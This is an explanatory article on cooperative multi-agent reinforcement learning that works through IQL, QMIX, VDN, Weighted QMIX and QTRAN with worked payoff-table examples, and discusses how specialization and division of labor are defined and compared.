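# QMIX, MAPPO and IQL: how they work and how they are compared on cooperation and specialization

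## Cooperative multi-agent learning: the basic ideas

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act for a shared reward. An agent can be anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a soldier in a video game or a program that controls a traffic light. Three of the field's standard algorithms are QMIX, multi-agent proximal policy optimization (MAPPO) and independent Q-learning (IQL). They are designed to raise the team's reward, and papers that propose a new method often use them as baselines. In January 2026, Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, measured how far each of them turns its learners into specialists, and reported that a rival method, in which the learners compete, did so 4.3 times as strongly. How to interpret that figure depends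 on what the three algorithms optimize and how specialization is defined.

### One agent learning from reward

A robot moving shelves in a warehouse illustrates the basic terms. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar test environment. The state is the full situation at one moment, here the positions of all the robots and shelves. The robot receives only an observation, which in that environment covers the 3-by-3 patch of floor around it. It then chooses an action, such as moving forward, turning or lifting a shelf. The state changes, and the robot receives a reward, a number that might be 1 when a requested shelf has reached its workstation and 0 otherwise.

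A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It can specify one action or give each action a probability. A single observation may leave out something that matters, such as a shelf the robot passed five steps earlier, so the policy usually depends on the agent's history, the sequence of its past observations and actions.

The reward at one step is a poor guide to whether that step was good. For example, an agent that lifts a shelf gets no reward until the shelf is delivered. Agents therefore learn to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given step on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

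The action value Q(s, a) is the return one can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values would need no further plan, because it could take the action with the highest value each time. Q-learning estimates them from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent corrects its estimate:

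Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one, where the fresh estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For example, if the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next action has value 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, the difference is 1.7, and the updated value is 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. During training the agent also sometimes tries a random action, because it learns nothing about actions it never takes.

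For one agent that sees the full state, this procedure converges to the correct values if the agent keeps exploring and α shrinks suitably over time, as Amato (2026) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent sees only part of the state, its history h replaces s. A table with one entry per history soon becomes too large, so modern versions train a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs a value for every action at once. To steady training, the DQN learns from random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer and computes the fresh estimates with an older copy of its own weights, called the target network. When the input is a history, the network is usually recurrent, meaning it carries an internal summary of the past from step to step.

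Policy gradient methods skip the detour through values and adjust the policy directly. Write π for the policy and ψ for its parameters, the weights of a neural network. The simplest update is

ψ ← ψ + α γ^t G_t ∇ log π(a_t | h_t)

where G_t is the return that the agent collected from step t onward. The gradient term ∇ log π gives the change in the weights that makes the chosen action a_t more likely, and G_t scales that change, so that actions with high returns after them gain probability fastest. Returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next. To reduce this noise, most methods subtract an estimate of the return to be expected at that history, and the action then gains probability only if things went better than expected. The policy goes by the name of actor in such a scheme, and the learned estimate by the name of critic. MAPPO is an actor-critic method, while QMIX and IQL both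 grow out of Q-learning.

### Several agents, one reward

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, and rules that connect them. At each step every agent i chooses an action a_i, and together these form the joint action **a** = (a_1, …, a_n). The state then changes from s to s′ with probability T(s, **a**, s′). The whole team receives a single reward R(s, **a**), and each agent receives its own observation, with a probability that depends on the joint action and the new state. A solution is a joint policy: one local policy per agent, each of which works from that agent's history alone. The objective is the expected team return,

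J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, **a**_t) ]

The reward is used only for learning. No local policy takes it as an input, so a trained team can still act in settings where no reward is computed.

Local views make the problem hard. If every agent saw the full state, one could solve for the best joint action in each state and have every agent carry out its part. This doesn't work when agents have separate histories, because no agent knows what the others have seen. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that solving such problems exactly over a finite number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even for a small number of agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore exist, and the worst-case time is most likely doubly exponential. For example, an agent with two actions, two possible observations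 and five steps to act can meet 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different observation histories. A policy must fix an action for each, so there are 2^31 policies, or about two billion. Two such agents have 2^62 joint policies, more than 10^18. Practical algorithms therefore look for good solutions instead of exact ones.

### What the agents share during training

The most direct approach is full centralization, in which a single controller receives all agents' observations and chooses all their actions, both during and after training. Any single-agent method then applies, with the joint action treated as one action. This gives the controller the most information, but the number of joint actions is the product of the number of actions each agent has. Eight agents with 10 actions each have 10^8 joint actions, and a ninth agent makes it 10^9. For eight agents, a standard deep Q-network would need a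 hundred million outputs, and each update would search all of them for the maximum, whereas eight separate networks would have 80 outputs in total. The number of possible joint observations grows in the same way.

Some methods avoid considering every joint action. Amato describes one, the Multi-Agent Transformer, which chooses the agents' actions one after another, each based on those already chosen. In the example, it considers 80 options instead of 10^8. But every agent must know what the others have seen and chosen, so the method can't be used with robots that cannot communicate.

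Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) avoids that requirement. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the learning algorithm has access to the histories of all agents and to the global state, but each agent's learned policy can depend only on that agent's own history. This suits developers, who usually train agents in a simulator, where the full state is available, and then deploy them where it is not. Amato notes that nobody has defined CTDE formally, and uses the term broadly to cover any information or coordination that is present in learning and absent in execution.

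In independent learning, each agent applies a single-agent method to its own history, its own actions and the shared reward, treating the other agents as part of the environment. This is the only option when agents must learn during deployment without centralized training beforehand. It is also simple and scales well. However, because the other agents are learning too, each agent faces an environment that keeps changing, and the convergence guarantee of single-agent Q-learning no longer holds.

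QMIX and MAPPO both use centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). QMIX gives each agent an individual value Q_i, which depends only on that agent's history and action. During training, a mixing network uses the full state to combine these values into a team value Q_tot for the joint action. The mixing network is not needed after training, because each agent acts on its Q_i alone. MAPPO gives each agent a policy that uses local information and trains it with a centralized critic. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that the critic can use global information the agents won't have during execution, because it is used only in training.

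IQL is an independent learner because it has neither a team value nor a centralized critic. Papoudakis and colleagues classify it this way, as does *Coordination Matters* (2026), which compares nine methods under the three arrangements. But Li groups QMIX, MAPPO and IQL together as baselines and attributes their lack of specialists to optimizing shared value functions or shared critics. That explanation fits QMIX and MAPPO, but it fits IQL only if the agents share something else.

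### Parameter sharing

Cooperating agents often share parameters, which means that one neural network serves all of them. Every agent's experience updates the same weights, so a team of eight produces eight times as much training data per step as a single agent would. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to Ming Tan's 1993 work, which researchers also cite for independent Q-learning.

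Agents that share a network can still behave differently because their histories differ. To let them differ further, designers usually add an agent identifier to the input. For agent i of n, this is a list of n numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in position i. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the identifier as adding an agent-specific shift to the features in the network's first hidden layer, with everything after that layer common to all agents. Researchers disagree about how different this allows the agents to become.

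Weight sharing is used in all three arrangements. Yu and colleagues share both the policy and the critic wherever agents have identical observation and action spaces, which was true of all but one of their tasks. Rashid and colleagues include agent identifiers in the input whenever the agent networks of QMIX share weights. Their software, PyMARL, is a common basis for experiments in the field and includes both IQL and QMIX. It originally assumed shared weights for both, but Papoudakis and colleagues extended it so that users could switch sharing off.

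As a result, the name IQL covers two different methods. In the strict version, each agent has its own network and learns only from its own experience. In the other, agents share a network and learn from one another's experience. Amato counts this second version as a form of CTDE, because agents that learned separately in the field could not learn this way. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, calling training with a shared Q-network "centralized" and keeping the name independent Q-learning for separate networks. According to the paper, a shared network makes better use of data, while separate networks fit each agent's role better but take longer to train. If a results table lists "IQL" without mentioning sharing, readers can't tell which version was run, and the difference could matter a good deal in a study of specialization.

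### Cooperation, coordination, specialization and division of labor

Cooperation means acting to increase the team return, which is the only objective in a Dec-POMDP because the agents have no individual rewards. The team return does not depend on which agent earned it. For example, two robots that deliver five shelves each earn the same return as a pair in which one delivers ten and the other stands aside, provided the deliveries happen at the same times.

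Coordination means fitting actions to one another. Amato gives a small example in which it fails even though every agent has learned its values perfectly. Two agents have two actions each, and the team does well if both take their first action or both take their second, and badly if they differ. Each agent's individual values for its two actions are tied, so even a cooperative team can end up with mismatched actions when each agent takes an action that is best by its own estimate. *Coordination Matters* found that task scores were not enough to characterize how independent learners coordinated.

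An agent specializes when it concentrates its behavior on a subset of tasks, conditions or methods. In Li's study the conditions are regimes, which are recurring states of an environment such as a rising or a falling market, and a learner specializes as it comes to favor one regime over the rest. A team has division of labor when its agents specialize in different things. In *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, Kreider, Janzen and colleagues (2022) use a definition from biology, under which each individual is consistent in the tasks it chooses and individuals differ from one another.

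Both halves of that definition are necessary. If four learners each specialize in a different one of four regimes, the team has division of labor. If all four specialize in the same regime, such as a rising market, each is still a perfect specialist but the team has no division of labor. Li acknowledges this case in a proof about environments with a single dominant regime, where every learner has a high specialization score but the population has no diversity. An average of individual scores therefore cannot establish that a team has divided its work.

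In the simulated animal groups of Kreider and colleagues, by contrast, individuals can forage or nurse. When foragers keep all their food, every individual alternates between the two tasks, so both get done without anyone specializing.

*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) uses the terms differently. It defines specialization as the differentiation of agents' policies, capabilities or roles, and measures it by how far the agents' action distributions diverge. Because this measure compares agents with each other, four identical specialists would show no specialization. It is closer to what biologists call division of labor, and its values are not comparable with Li's.

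Specialization does not always help the team. One example is a study of wasp colonies, *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*. In a team of learning agents, the effect of specialization on the return also depends on the task, and maximizing the team return favors specialists only where they raise it.

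## IQL: each agent learns its own action values

Independent Q-learning (IQL) runs ordinary single-agent Q-learning separately for each member of a team. Researchers usually credit it to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), which compared independent learners with agents that shared observations, experience or learned policies. The agents were hunters on a grid, learning to catch prey that moved at random. When one hunter could make a catch alone, sharing experience or policies sped up learning but did not change the hunters' final performance.

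When catching prey required two hunters, the independent learners did much worse. With two prey on the grid, each hunter learned to head straight for one, and if they picked different prey, neither hunter caught anything. Tan attributed this to the hunters ignoring each other, since their observations did not distinguish a nearby partner from a distant one. Hunters that could also observe their partner learned more slowly at first but eventually did much better, though the number of states they had to learn about grows exponentially with the number of agents. Tan left open whether identical agents could learn to divide jobs and specialize.

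The deep version replaces each agent's table of values with a deep Q-network. Rashid and colleagues credit this step to a 2017 paper by Tampuu and colleagues, who trained two independent networks to play the video game Pong.

### One update

Agent i has a recurrent network Q_i with weights θ_i, a target network with weights θ_i⁻, and its own replay buffer. Training then goes as follows in the version that Amato sets out:

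1. At history h_i, the agent takes the action with the highest Q_i, or a random action with probability ε.
2. The environment responds to the joint action. Agent i receives its own observation o_i and the team reward r, and stores a_i, o_i and r.
3. After the episode, the agent draws a stored episode from its buffer and runs the network through it from the start, so that the internal summary matches the history at each step.
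4. At each step it computes the target y_i = r + γ max_a′ Q_i(h_i′, a′; θ_i⁻), where h_i′ is the old history extended by a_i and o_i.
5. It adjusts θ_i to reduce the squared error (y_i − Q_i(h_i, a_i; θ_i))².
6. Every so many episodes, it copies θ_i into θ_i⁻.

The target doesn't include the teammates' actions, their observations or the global state, but r and o_i depend on what every agent did. Q_i(h_i, a_i) is therefore an average over what the teammates did when agent i took a_i at h_i. If two robots earn a reward of 1 only by lifting a shelf together, and the partner lifts half the time, then lifting is worth 0.5. Agent i cannot learn that lifting is worth 1 when the partner lifts and 0 when it doesn't.

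### Teammates that keep changing

If the teammates' policies are fixed, this average is well defined, and agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the teammates' histories are part of the hidden state. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that this equivalence is exact for frozen teammates and fails when they are learning. Because teammates do learn during training, the same action at the same history brings different rewards later in training than it did earlier. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

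IQL therefore lacks the convergence guarantee of single-agent Q-learning and can fail to converge. According to Amato, researchers still don't know which assumptions would make it converge, or what it would converge to.

Exploration makes things worse because one agent's random action looks to the others like a change in the environment. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, measure this by the probability that at least one of n agents is exploring, 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.05, that is about 10% of steps for two agents and 34% for eight.

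### Stale experience

A replay buffer adds another problem because it mixes experience from different stages of the teammates' learning. Suppose the shelf-lifting partner lifted a third of the time early in training and now always lifts. If half the buffer comes from each period, lifting appears to succeed two-thirds of the time, although it now succeeds every time.

Some early deep multi-agent work kept buffers short or switched replay off. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead tested two corrections for stale data. Each agent controlled one marine in StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five. Agents without replay did poorly throughout. Ordinary replay did better in every case, so stale data did less harm in these battles than having no replay.

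Importance sampling is the correction with the firmer theoretical basis. The agent stores the probability of its teammates' actions with each experience. When it replays the experience, it weights the error by the ratio of those actions' probability under the teammates' current policies to the stored probability. Experiences that relied on behavior the teammates have since dropped therefore count for little. The method needs access to the teammates' policies, so training is no longer independent, and it is only approximate when agents see only part of the state. The weights also became erratic as exploration fell, until few experiences contributed much. Importance sampling helped slightly with networks that had no memory.

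The simpler correction, which Foerster and colleagues call a fingerprint, adds the training iteration and the current exploration rate to the network's input. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training. This greatly improved memoryless networks. Recurrent networks gained less, and nothing in the three-against-three battles, because a history full of random-looking moves already shows that an episode comes from early in training. The drawback is that the function is somewhat harder to learn, since the network must fit the same value to many fingerprints once the policies have settled.

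Another problem, Amato notes, is that agents with separate buffers learn from different episodes at the same moment. If all agents use buffers of the same size and agree on a random seed beforehand, they draw the same episode and time step without exchanging any data.

### A game that independent learners lose

IQL would fail at some tasks even with perfect data. *QTRAN* (Son et al., 2019) used a one-step game in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the payoff in the table.

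| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A). At the start of training, though, agents usually explore at random. Against a teammate that picks each action a third of the time, the values are

Q(A) = (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.33

Q(B) = Q(C) = (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4

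Each agent therefore learns to prefer B or C, even though the two agents receive the payoff of 8 in one play out of nine. These estimates are correct, because B is a better reply than A to a random teammate.

If the teammate plays A with probability p, then A is worth 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12, while B and C are worth −12p. A is better only if 20p − 12 > −12p, or p > 0.375. Random play gives p = 0.333, which is slightly too low, so the agents learn to avoid A, and this lowers p further. Once both agents prefer B and explore 30% of the time, each plays A with probability 0.1, so A is worth −10 and B is worth −1.2. As exploration fades, the agents settle on a payoff of 0. If both agents instead came to prefer A at the same exploration rate, p would be 0.8, A would be worth 4 and B −9.6, and they would continue to prefer A.

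Papers still used the game as a test in 2025, including *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The failure is usually called relative overgeneralization, and *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) links it, as above, to teammates that choose actions uniformly during training.

Matignon and colleagues measured the effect in the climbing game, a similar game with a best payoff of 11 and penalties of −30. With a teammate that acts at random, its three actions have average payoffs of −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, and the best joint action requires the first. Plain independent Q-learning found that joint action in 16% of 500 trials, even with a tuned exploration schedule. In another game with heavy penalties for mismatched actions, its success rate ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on how the agents reduced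 their exploration.

### Optimistic learners and what they give up

Most fixes for this failure assume that a bad result is probably a teammate's mistake. Distributed Q-learning treats every bad result this way and never lowers an estimate. In the game above, A keeps the value 8 and B the value 0, so both agents choose A. With an added rule for choosing among equally good actions, the method provably finds the best joint policy if agents see the full state and the environment is deterministic.

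Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme. It uses a learning rate α when the new estimate is higher than the old one and a smaller rate β when it is lower. Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, again with a random teammate. The value of A settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

0.1 × (1/3) × (8 − Q) = 0.01 × (2/3) × (Q + 12)

This gives Q(A) = 4.67. The same calculation gives −0.57 for B, so A now comes out ahead.

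Optimism fails when the rewards themselves are noisy, because a lucky draw then looks like good teamwork. In one version of the climbing game, the second-best joint action pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. A learner that never lowers its estimates values it at 14, and a hysteretic learner with the rates above values it at 12.7. Both figures exceed the 11 that the best joint action pays. The success rates that Matignon and colleagues report follow this pattern:

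| Method | Steady payoffs | One noisy payoff | All payoffs noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |

Lenient Q-learning starts out optimistic and becomes less so with experience. Each pair of history and action has a temperature T, and the agent ignores a downward correction with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. The temperature falls every time the agent updates that pair, so the agent is more likely to ignore early failures than later ones. Rashid and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison in which leniency outperformed hysteretic learning on cooperative games with randomness. The method needs a second table as large as the table of action values, and both grow exponentially with the length of the history. It also has several settings that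 depend on one another, and Matignon and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it was too difficult to tune.

Another approach removes the non-stationarity by letting agents take turns, so that one learns while the others stay fixed. *MA2QL* (2022) tried this on a game whose best joint action gives a reward of 11. The agents that took turns found that action, while IQL settled on a worse one. In general, though, taking turns is only guaranteed to reach a joint policy that no agent can improve alone. In the 8/−12/0 game, (B, B) is such a policy, because an agent whose teammate always plays B loses 12 by switching to A. The agents also need some way to agree on whose turn it is.

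### What IQL keeps in its favor

IQL uses no information about the team during training except the shared reward, so it can run without a simulator or central computer. Its computation grows only linearly with the number of agents, because each agent learns values for its own actions and not for joint actions.

Large teams are not necessarily hard for IQL, either. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 small actuators, each an independent learner, that had to push an object to a goal. After 300 trials, plain independent Q-learning took about 20 steps, while the best possible policy without noise takes 3. The policies were unstable, but the team learned. At most 16 actuators could affect the object at once, and Matignon and colleagues argue that difficulty depends more on how many agents interact than on how many there are. In a noisy game where every agent's choice mattered, success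 fell from 100% with two agents to 10% with five.

IQL also applies to competitive and mixed settings, because each agent can use its own reward in the target instead of the team's without changing the rest of the update. But it isn't necessarily reliable there. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) warns that naive independent Q-learning can easily diverge, and develops a modified version for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Agents can also learn independently with policy gradients, as in independent PPO.

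These advantages apply only to the strict version of IQL, because agents that share one network need a common training phase. Amato notes that even the strict version usually assumes that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same experience, which agents learning separately in the field may not do.

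## QMIX: combining individual values into a team value

An IQL agent learns from the team reward and cannot separate its own contribution from its teammates'. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) keeps the individual values Q_i but trains them together. A mixing network combines them into the team value Q_tot, which the learning algorithm fits to the team return.

The scheme works only if the agents' separate choices amount to the best joint choice. Son and colleagues gave this requirement its usual name, individual-global-max (IGM), and defined it as

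argmax_**a** Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = ( argmax_a₁ Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax_aₙ Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

where **h** stands for the histories of all agents. IGM requires only that Q_tot and the individual values agree on the best action. Q_tot can satisfy it and still be wrong about the game.

### From observations to a team value

In the StarCraft experiments of Rashid and colleagues, training went as follows:

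1. Each agent's recurrent network takes in the latest observation and the agent's previous action, updates an internal summary of 64 numbers, and outputs a Q_i for every action.
2. The agents choose actions as in IQL, by what researchers call the ε-greedy rule. A replay buffer keeps the latest 5,000 episodes, including the global states.
3. After every episode, the algorithm draws 32 stored episodes and runs the agent networks through them. At each step it keeps one number per agent, the Q_i of the action that the agent actually took.
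4. The mixing network turns these n numbers into Q_tot.
5. The algorithm computes the target y = r + γ max_**a**′ Q_tot(**h**′, **a**′, s′; θ⁻), where θ⁻ are the weights of a target network that includes the mixing network.
6. It adjusts the agent networks and the mixing network at once to reduce the squared error (y − Q_tot)².
7. Every 200 episodes, it copies the current weights into θ⁻.

The mixing network has one hidden layer of 32 units. If **q** is the list of chosen Q_i, it computes

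Q_tot = w_2(s) · ELU( W_1(s) **q** + b_1(s) ) + b_2(s)

The ELU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and bends negative ones so that they level off at −1. The more common ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which could cut off the learning signal to every agent when the inputs are negative.

Small additional networks called hypernetworks take the state s as input and output the weights W_1 and w_2 and the biases b_1 and b_2. They take the absolute values of W_1 and w_2 as the last step, so the mixing weights are never negative, while the biases can have either sign. If the state went straight into a network with non-negative weights, Q_tot could never fall as, say, an enemy's health rose. With hypernetworks, Q_tot can depend on the state in any way, and only its dependence on the agents' values is restricted.

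The maximum in step 5 is over all joint actions, but IGM lets the algorithm compute it without evaluating each one. The algorithm finds each agent's highest Q_i and passes those n values through the mixing network once.

In step 6, the correction to agent i's network is proportional to the error in Q_tot multiplied by ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i, the rate at which the team value rises with that agent's value. This slope changes with the state and determines how strongly the error affects each agent's network. No agent receives a reward of its own, so Q_i doesn't estimate a return by itself. At execution, it is used only to rank the agent's actions.

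### Why monotonic mixing gives IGM

Non-negative mixing weights make Q_tot monotonic: ∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent, so raising any Q_i never lowers Q_tot. To see that this is enough for IGM, write Q_tot = f(Q_1, …, Q_n) in a given state and take any joint action **a**. Replace agent 1's value with the highest value it has for any action. Since f never falls when Q_1 rises, Q_tot stays the same or goes up. Doing the same for each agent in turn gives

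f(Q_1(a_1), …, Q_n(a_n)) ≤ f(max Q_1, Q_2(a_2), …, Q_n(a_n)) ≤ … ≤ f(max Q_1, …, max Q_n)

The last expression is the team value when every agent takes its own best action, and no joint action has a higher value. If some slopes are zero, other joint actions may have the same value.

Monotonicity isn't necessary for IGM, though. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the payoffs are 2 for (A, A), 1 for (A, B) and (B, A), and 8 for (B, B). Agent 1 does better with A if agent 2 plays A, and better with B if agent 2 plays B, so no monotonic function of Q_1 and Q_2 reproduces the table. But IGM holds for the exact payoffs if both agents value B above A, because their choices then give the best joint action, (B, B). The best monotonic fit to this table also selects (B, B), since it gives 8 to that joint action and 1.33, the average of the other three payoffs, to each of the others.

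### Adding the values instead: VDN

QMIX grew out of a simpler method, value decomposition networks (VDN), which adds the individual values:

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

VDN, which sums the agents' values, also satisfies IGM because a sum is monotonic, with every slope equal to 1. It does not use the global state. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues designed VDN partly to address the "lazy agent" problem, as they describe in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). In a two-player football team rewarded for goals, for example, shots by the weaker player lower the average result, so that player may learn to stop shooting. Sunehag and colleagues found that central controllers failed in a similar way, learning policies with one active agent and one idle one. On their two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than both central control and independent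 learning. For tasks that need specialized roles, they gave each agent an identifier when the agents shared weights.

A two-step game from Rashid and colleagues illustrates the cost of simple addition. Agent 1 first chooses between two second-round games. One pays 7 whatever the agents do. The other has these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
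| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to enter the second game and play (B, B) for a payoff of 8. If all four joint actions count equally, the best additive fit starts from the average payoff, 2.5. The payoff averages 0.5 when a given agent plays A and 4.5 when it plays B, so each agent's choice lowers or raises the estimate by 2. The fit is therefore −1.5 for (A, A), 2.5 for the mixed pairs and 6.5 for (B, B). Since 6.5 is less than 7, VDN takes the sure payoff of 7. In the experiment, VDN learned a value of 6.51 for (B, B).

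QMIX learned 0, 1, 1 and 8, and earned 8. A single hidden unit is enough to do this. Let both agents have Q_i(A) = 0 and Q_i(B) = 1, and let

Q_tot = 1 + ELU(7Q_1 + 7Q_2 − 7)

This gives 0.001 for (A, A), 1 for the mixed pairs and 8 for (B, B). IQL also got only 7 in this game, as expected, because B yields an average of only (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 with a random teammate.

VDN's failure depends on the training data as well as on its restriction to sums. Rashid and colleagues had the agents act at random throughout training, to isolate what each method could represent. If each agent instead plays A with probability p in the second game, the best additive fit values (B, B) at 8 − 6p². This is 6.5 at p = 0.5, but it exceeds the first game's payoff of 7 once p falls below 0.41. Agents that explored less would therefore give VDN an estimate good enough to choose the second game.

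It is also unclear how much QMIX's non-linearity matters in larger tasks. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX's learned mixing functions were close to linear at nearly every step on three StarCraft maps where it clearly beat VDN. When they removed the ELU but kept both layers of the mixing network, this version performed about as well as QMIX, falling slightly behind on one map. A single linear layer can represent exactly the same functions as this version, but it did worse on two of the three maps. They concluded that the second layer mainly makes training faster. Access to the state also accounted for part of QMIX's gain over VDN, since VDN improved when they added a state-dependent term.

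### What monotonic mixing cannot fit

No monotonic mixer can exactly represent the 8/−12/0 game on which independent learners fail. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 gets 8 from A and −12 from B, so Q_1(A) must be higher than Q_1(B). If agent 2 plays B, agent 1 gets −12 from A and 0 from B, so Q_1(B) must be higher than Q_1(A). Both cannot hold, because Q_1 does not depend on agent 2's current action. The same problem arises when two robots must lift a heavy shelf together and the shelf falls if only one of them lifts. In general, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

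*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) treats QMIX as a projection that computes the target values and then finds the monotonic function with the smallest squared error, weighting all joint actions equally. For the 8/−12/0 game, the paper gives a function that assigns −12 to every joint action involving A and 0 to the rest, so the agents avoid A. Its squared error is (8 + 12)² = 400. A better monotonic fit assigns 8 to (A, A) and −6 to the other eight joint actions. Its squared error is 8 × 6² = 288, and it picks the right action. Equal weighting thus doesn't explain why trained QMIX fails in this game, as Son and colleagues found. Nor does a shortage of data, because their agents acted at random throughout and so tried every joint action about equally often. A likelier cause is that training improves the fit in small steps and can stop before reaching the best one. With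 a random teammate, A has the lowest average payoff, so the agents probably start by ranking it last. The best fit with that ranking assigns −8 to every joint action involving A and 0 to the rest. Its squared error is 320, and no small change to the values reduces it.

A small change to the payoffs makes even the best fit choose wrongly. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this table:

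| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

The best monotonic fit that ranks (A, A) highest assigns −5 to every other joint action and has a total squared error of 410. Assigning −8 to every joint action involving A, 5 to (C, C) and 1 to the remaining three reduces the error to 326. If all joint actions are weighted equally, QMIX would therefore choose (C, C) and earn 5 instead of 8, no matter how large its network or how complete its data.

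Partial observation adds another limit. An agent that can't tell two states apart must rank its actions the same way in both, even if the best action differs. The mixing network receives the state as input, but it cannot reverse an agent's ranking.

### Weighted QMIX: fitting the best actions first

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer and changes the error it minimizes to

Σ_**a** w(s, **a**) ( Q(s, **a**) − Q_tot(s, **a**) )²

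In the central weighting, w is 1 for the best joint action and a smaller number α for all others. With α = 0.1 in the table above, the error of the fit that ranks (A, A) highest falls from 410 to 41, because all its errors are on down-weighted actions. No fit that ranks another joint action highest has an error as low. In the optimistic weighting, w is 1 wherever Q_tot is too low and α elsewhere, because an action whose value is too low might be the best. Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that for each weighting some α recovers the best joint action of any value function.

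Tao and colleagues contradict this for the central weighting with a payoff table for which no α works. A smaller table shows how that can happen. Its payoffs are 4 for (A, A), 0 for (A, B), and 3 for both (B, A) and (B, B). If agent 1 ranks B above A, a monotonic fit can give (A, A) and (B, A) the same value, just under 4, and match the other two payoffs exactly. With α = 0.1, the weighted error is 0.09. If agent 1 ranks A above B, the fit must value (A, B) at least as highly as (B, B), and the best it can do is set both to 1.5, for an error of 0.45. The first fit has the lower error for every α. It gives (A, A) and (B, A) the same Q_tot, but agent 1's own values favor B, so the team gets 3 instead of 4.

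In practice, the central version uses the agents' current choices in place of the best joint action, because finding that action would mean searching all joint actions. Both versions also need a second, unrestricted joint value network, with its own agent networks, to supply accurate targets. In a predator-prey task with eight agents, where a lone capture attempt carried a 2-point penalty, both versions learned to capture prey and QMIX did not. They also coped better than QMIX with long periods of random exploration on two StarCraft maps. On a harder map called corridor, both failed, but QMIX with extended exploration made some progress. Changing the design of the second network improved the result considerably, so that network was partly responsible for the failure.

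### QTRAN and QPLEX: representing more than monotonic functions

QTRAN, the method of Son and colleagues, learns an unrestricted joint value Q_jt alongside the individual values. It then asks the sum of the individual values to agree with Q_jt only at the agents' preferred joint action **ā**, and to be at least as high everywhere else:

Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) − Q_jt(**h**, **a**) + V(**h**) = 0 if **a** = **ā**, and ≥ 0 otherwise

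V is a correction that depends on the histories but not on the actions. In the 8/−12/0 game, suppose V = 0 and each agent has Q_i(A) = 4 and Q_i(B) = Q_i(C) = 0. The individual values sum to 8 at (A, A), which equals the payoff. They sum to 4 when only one agent plays A, well above the payoff of −12, and to 0 when neither does, which again equals the payoff. Both conditions hold, and the agents choose (A, A).

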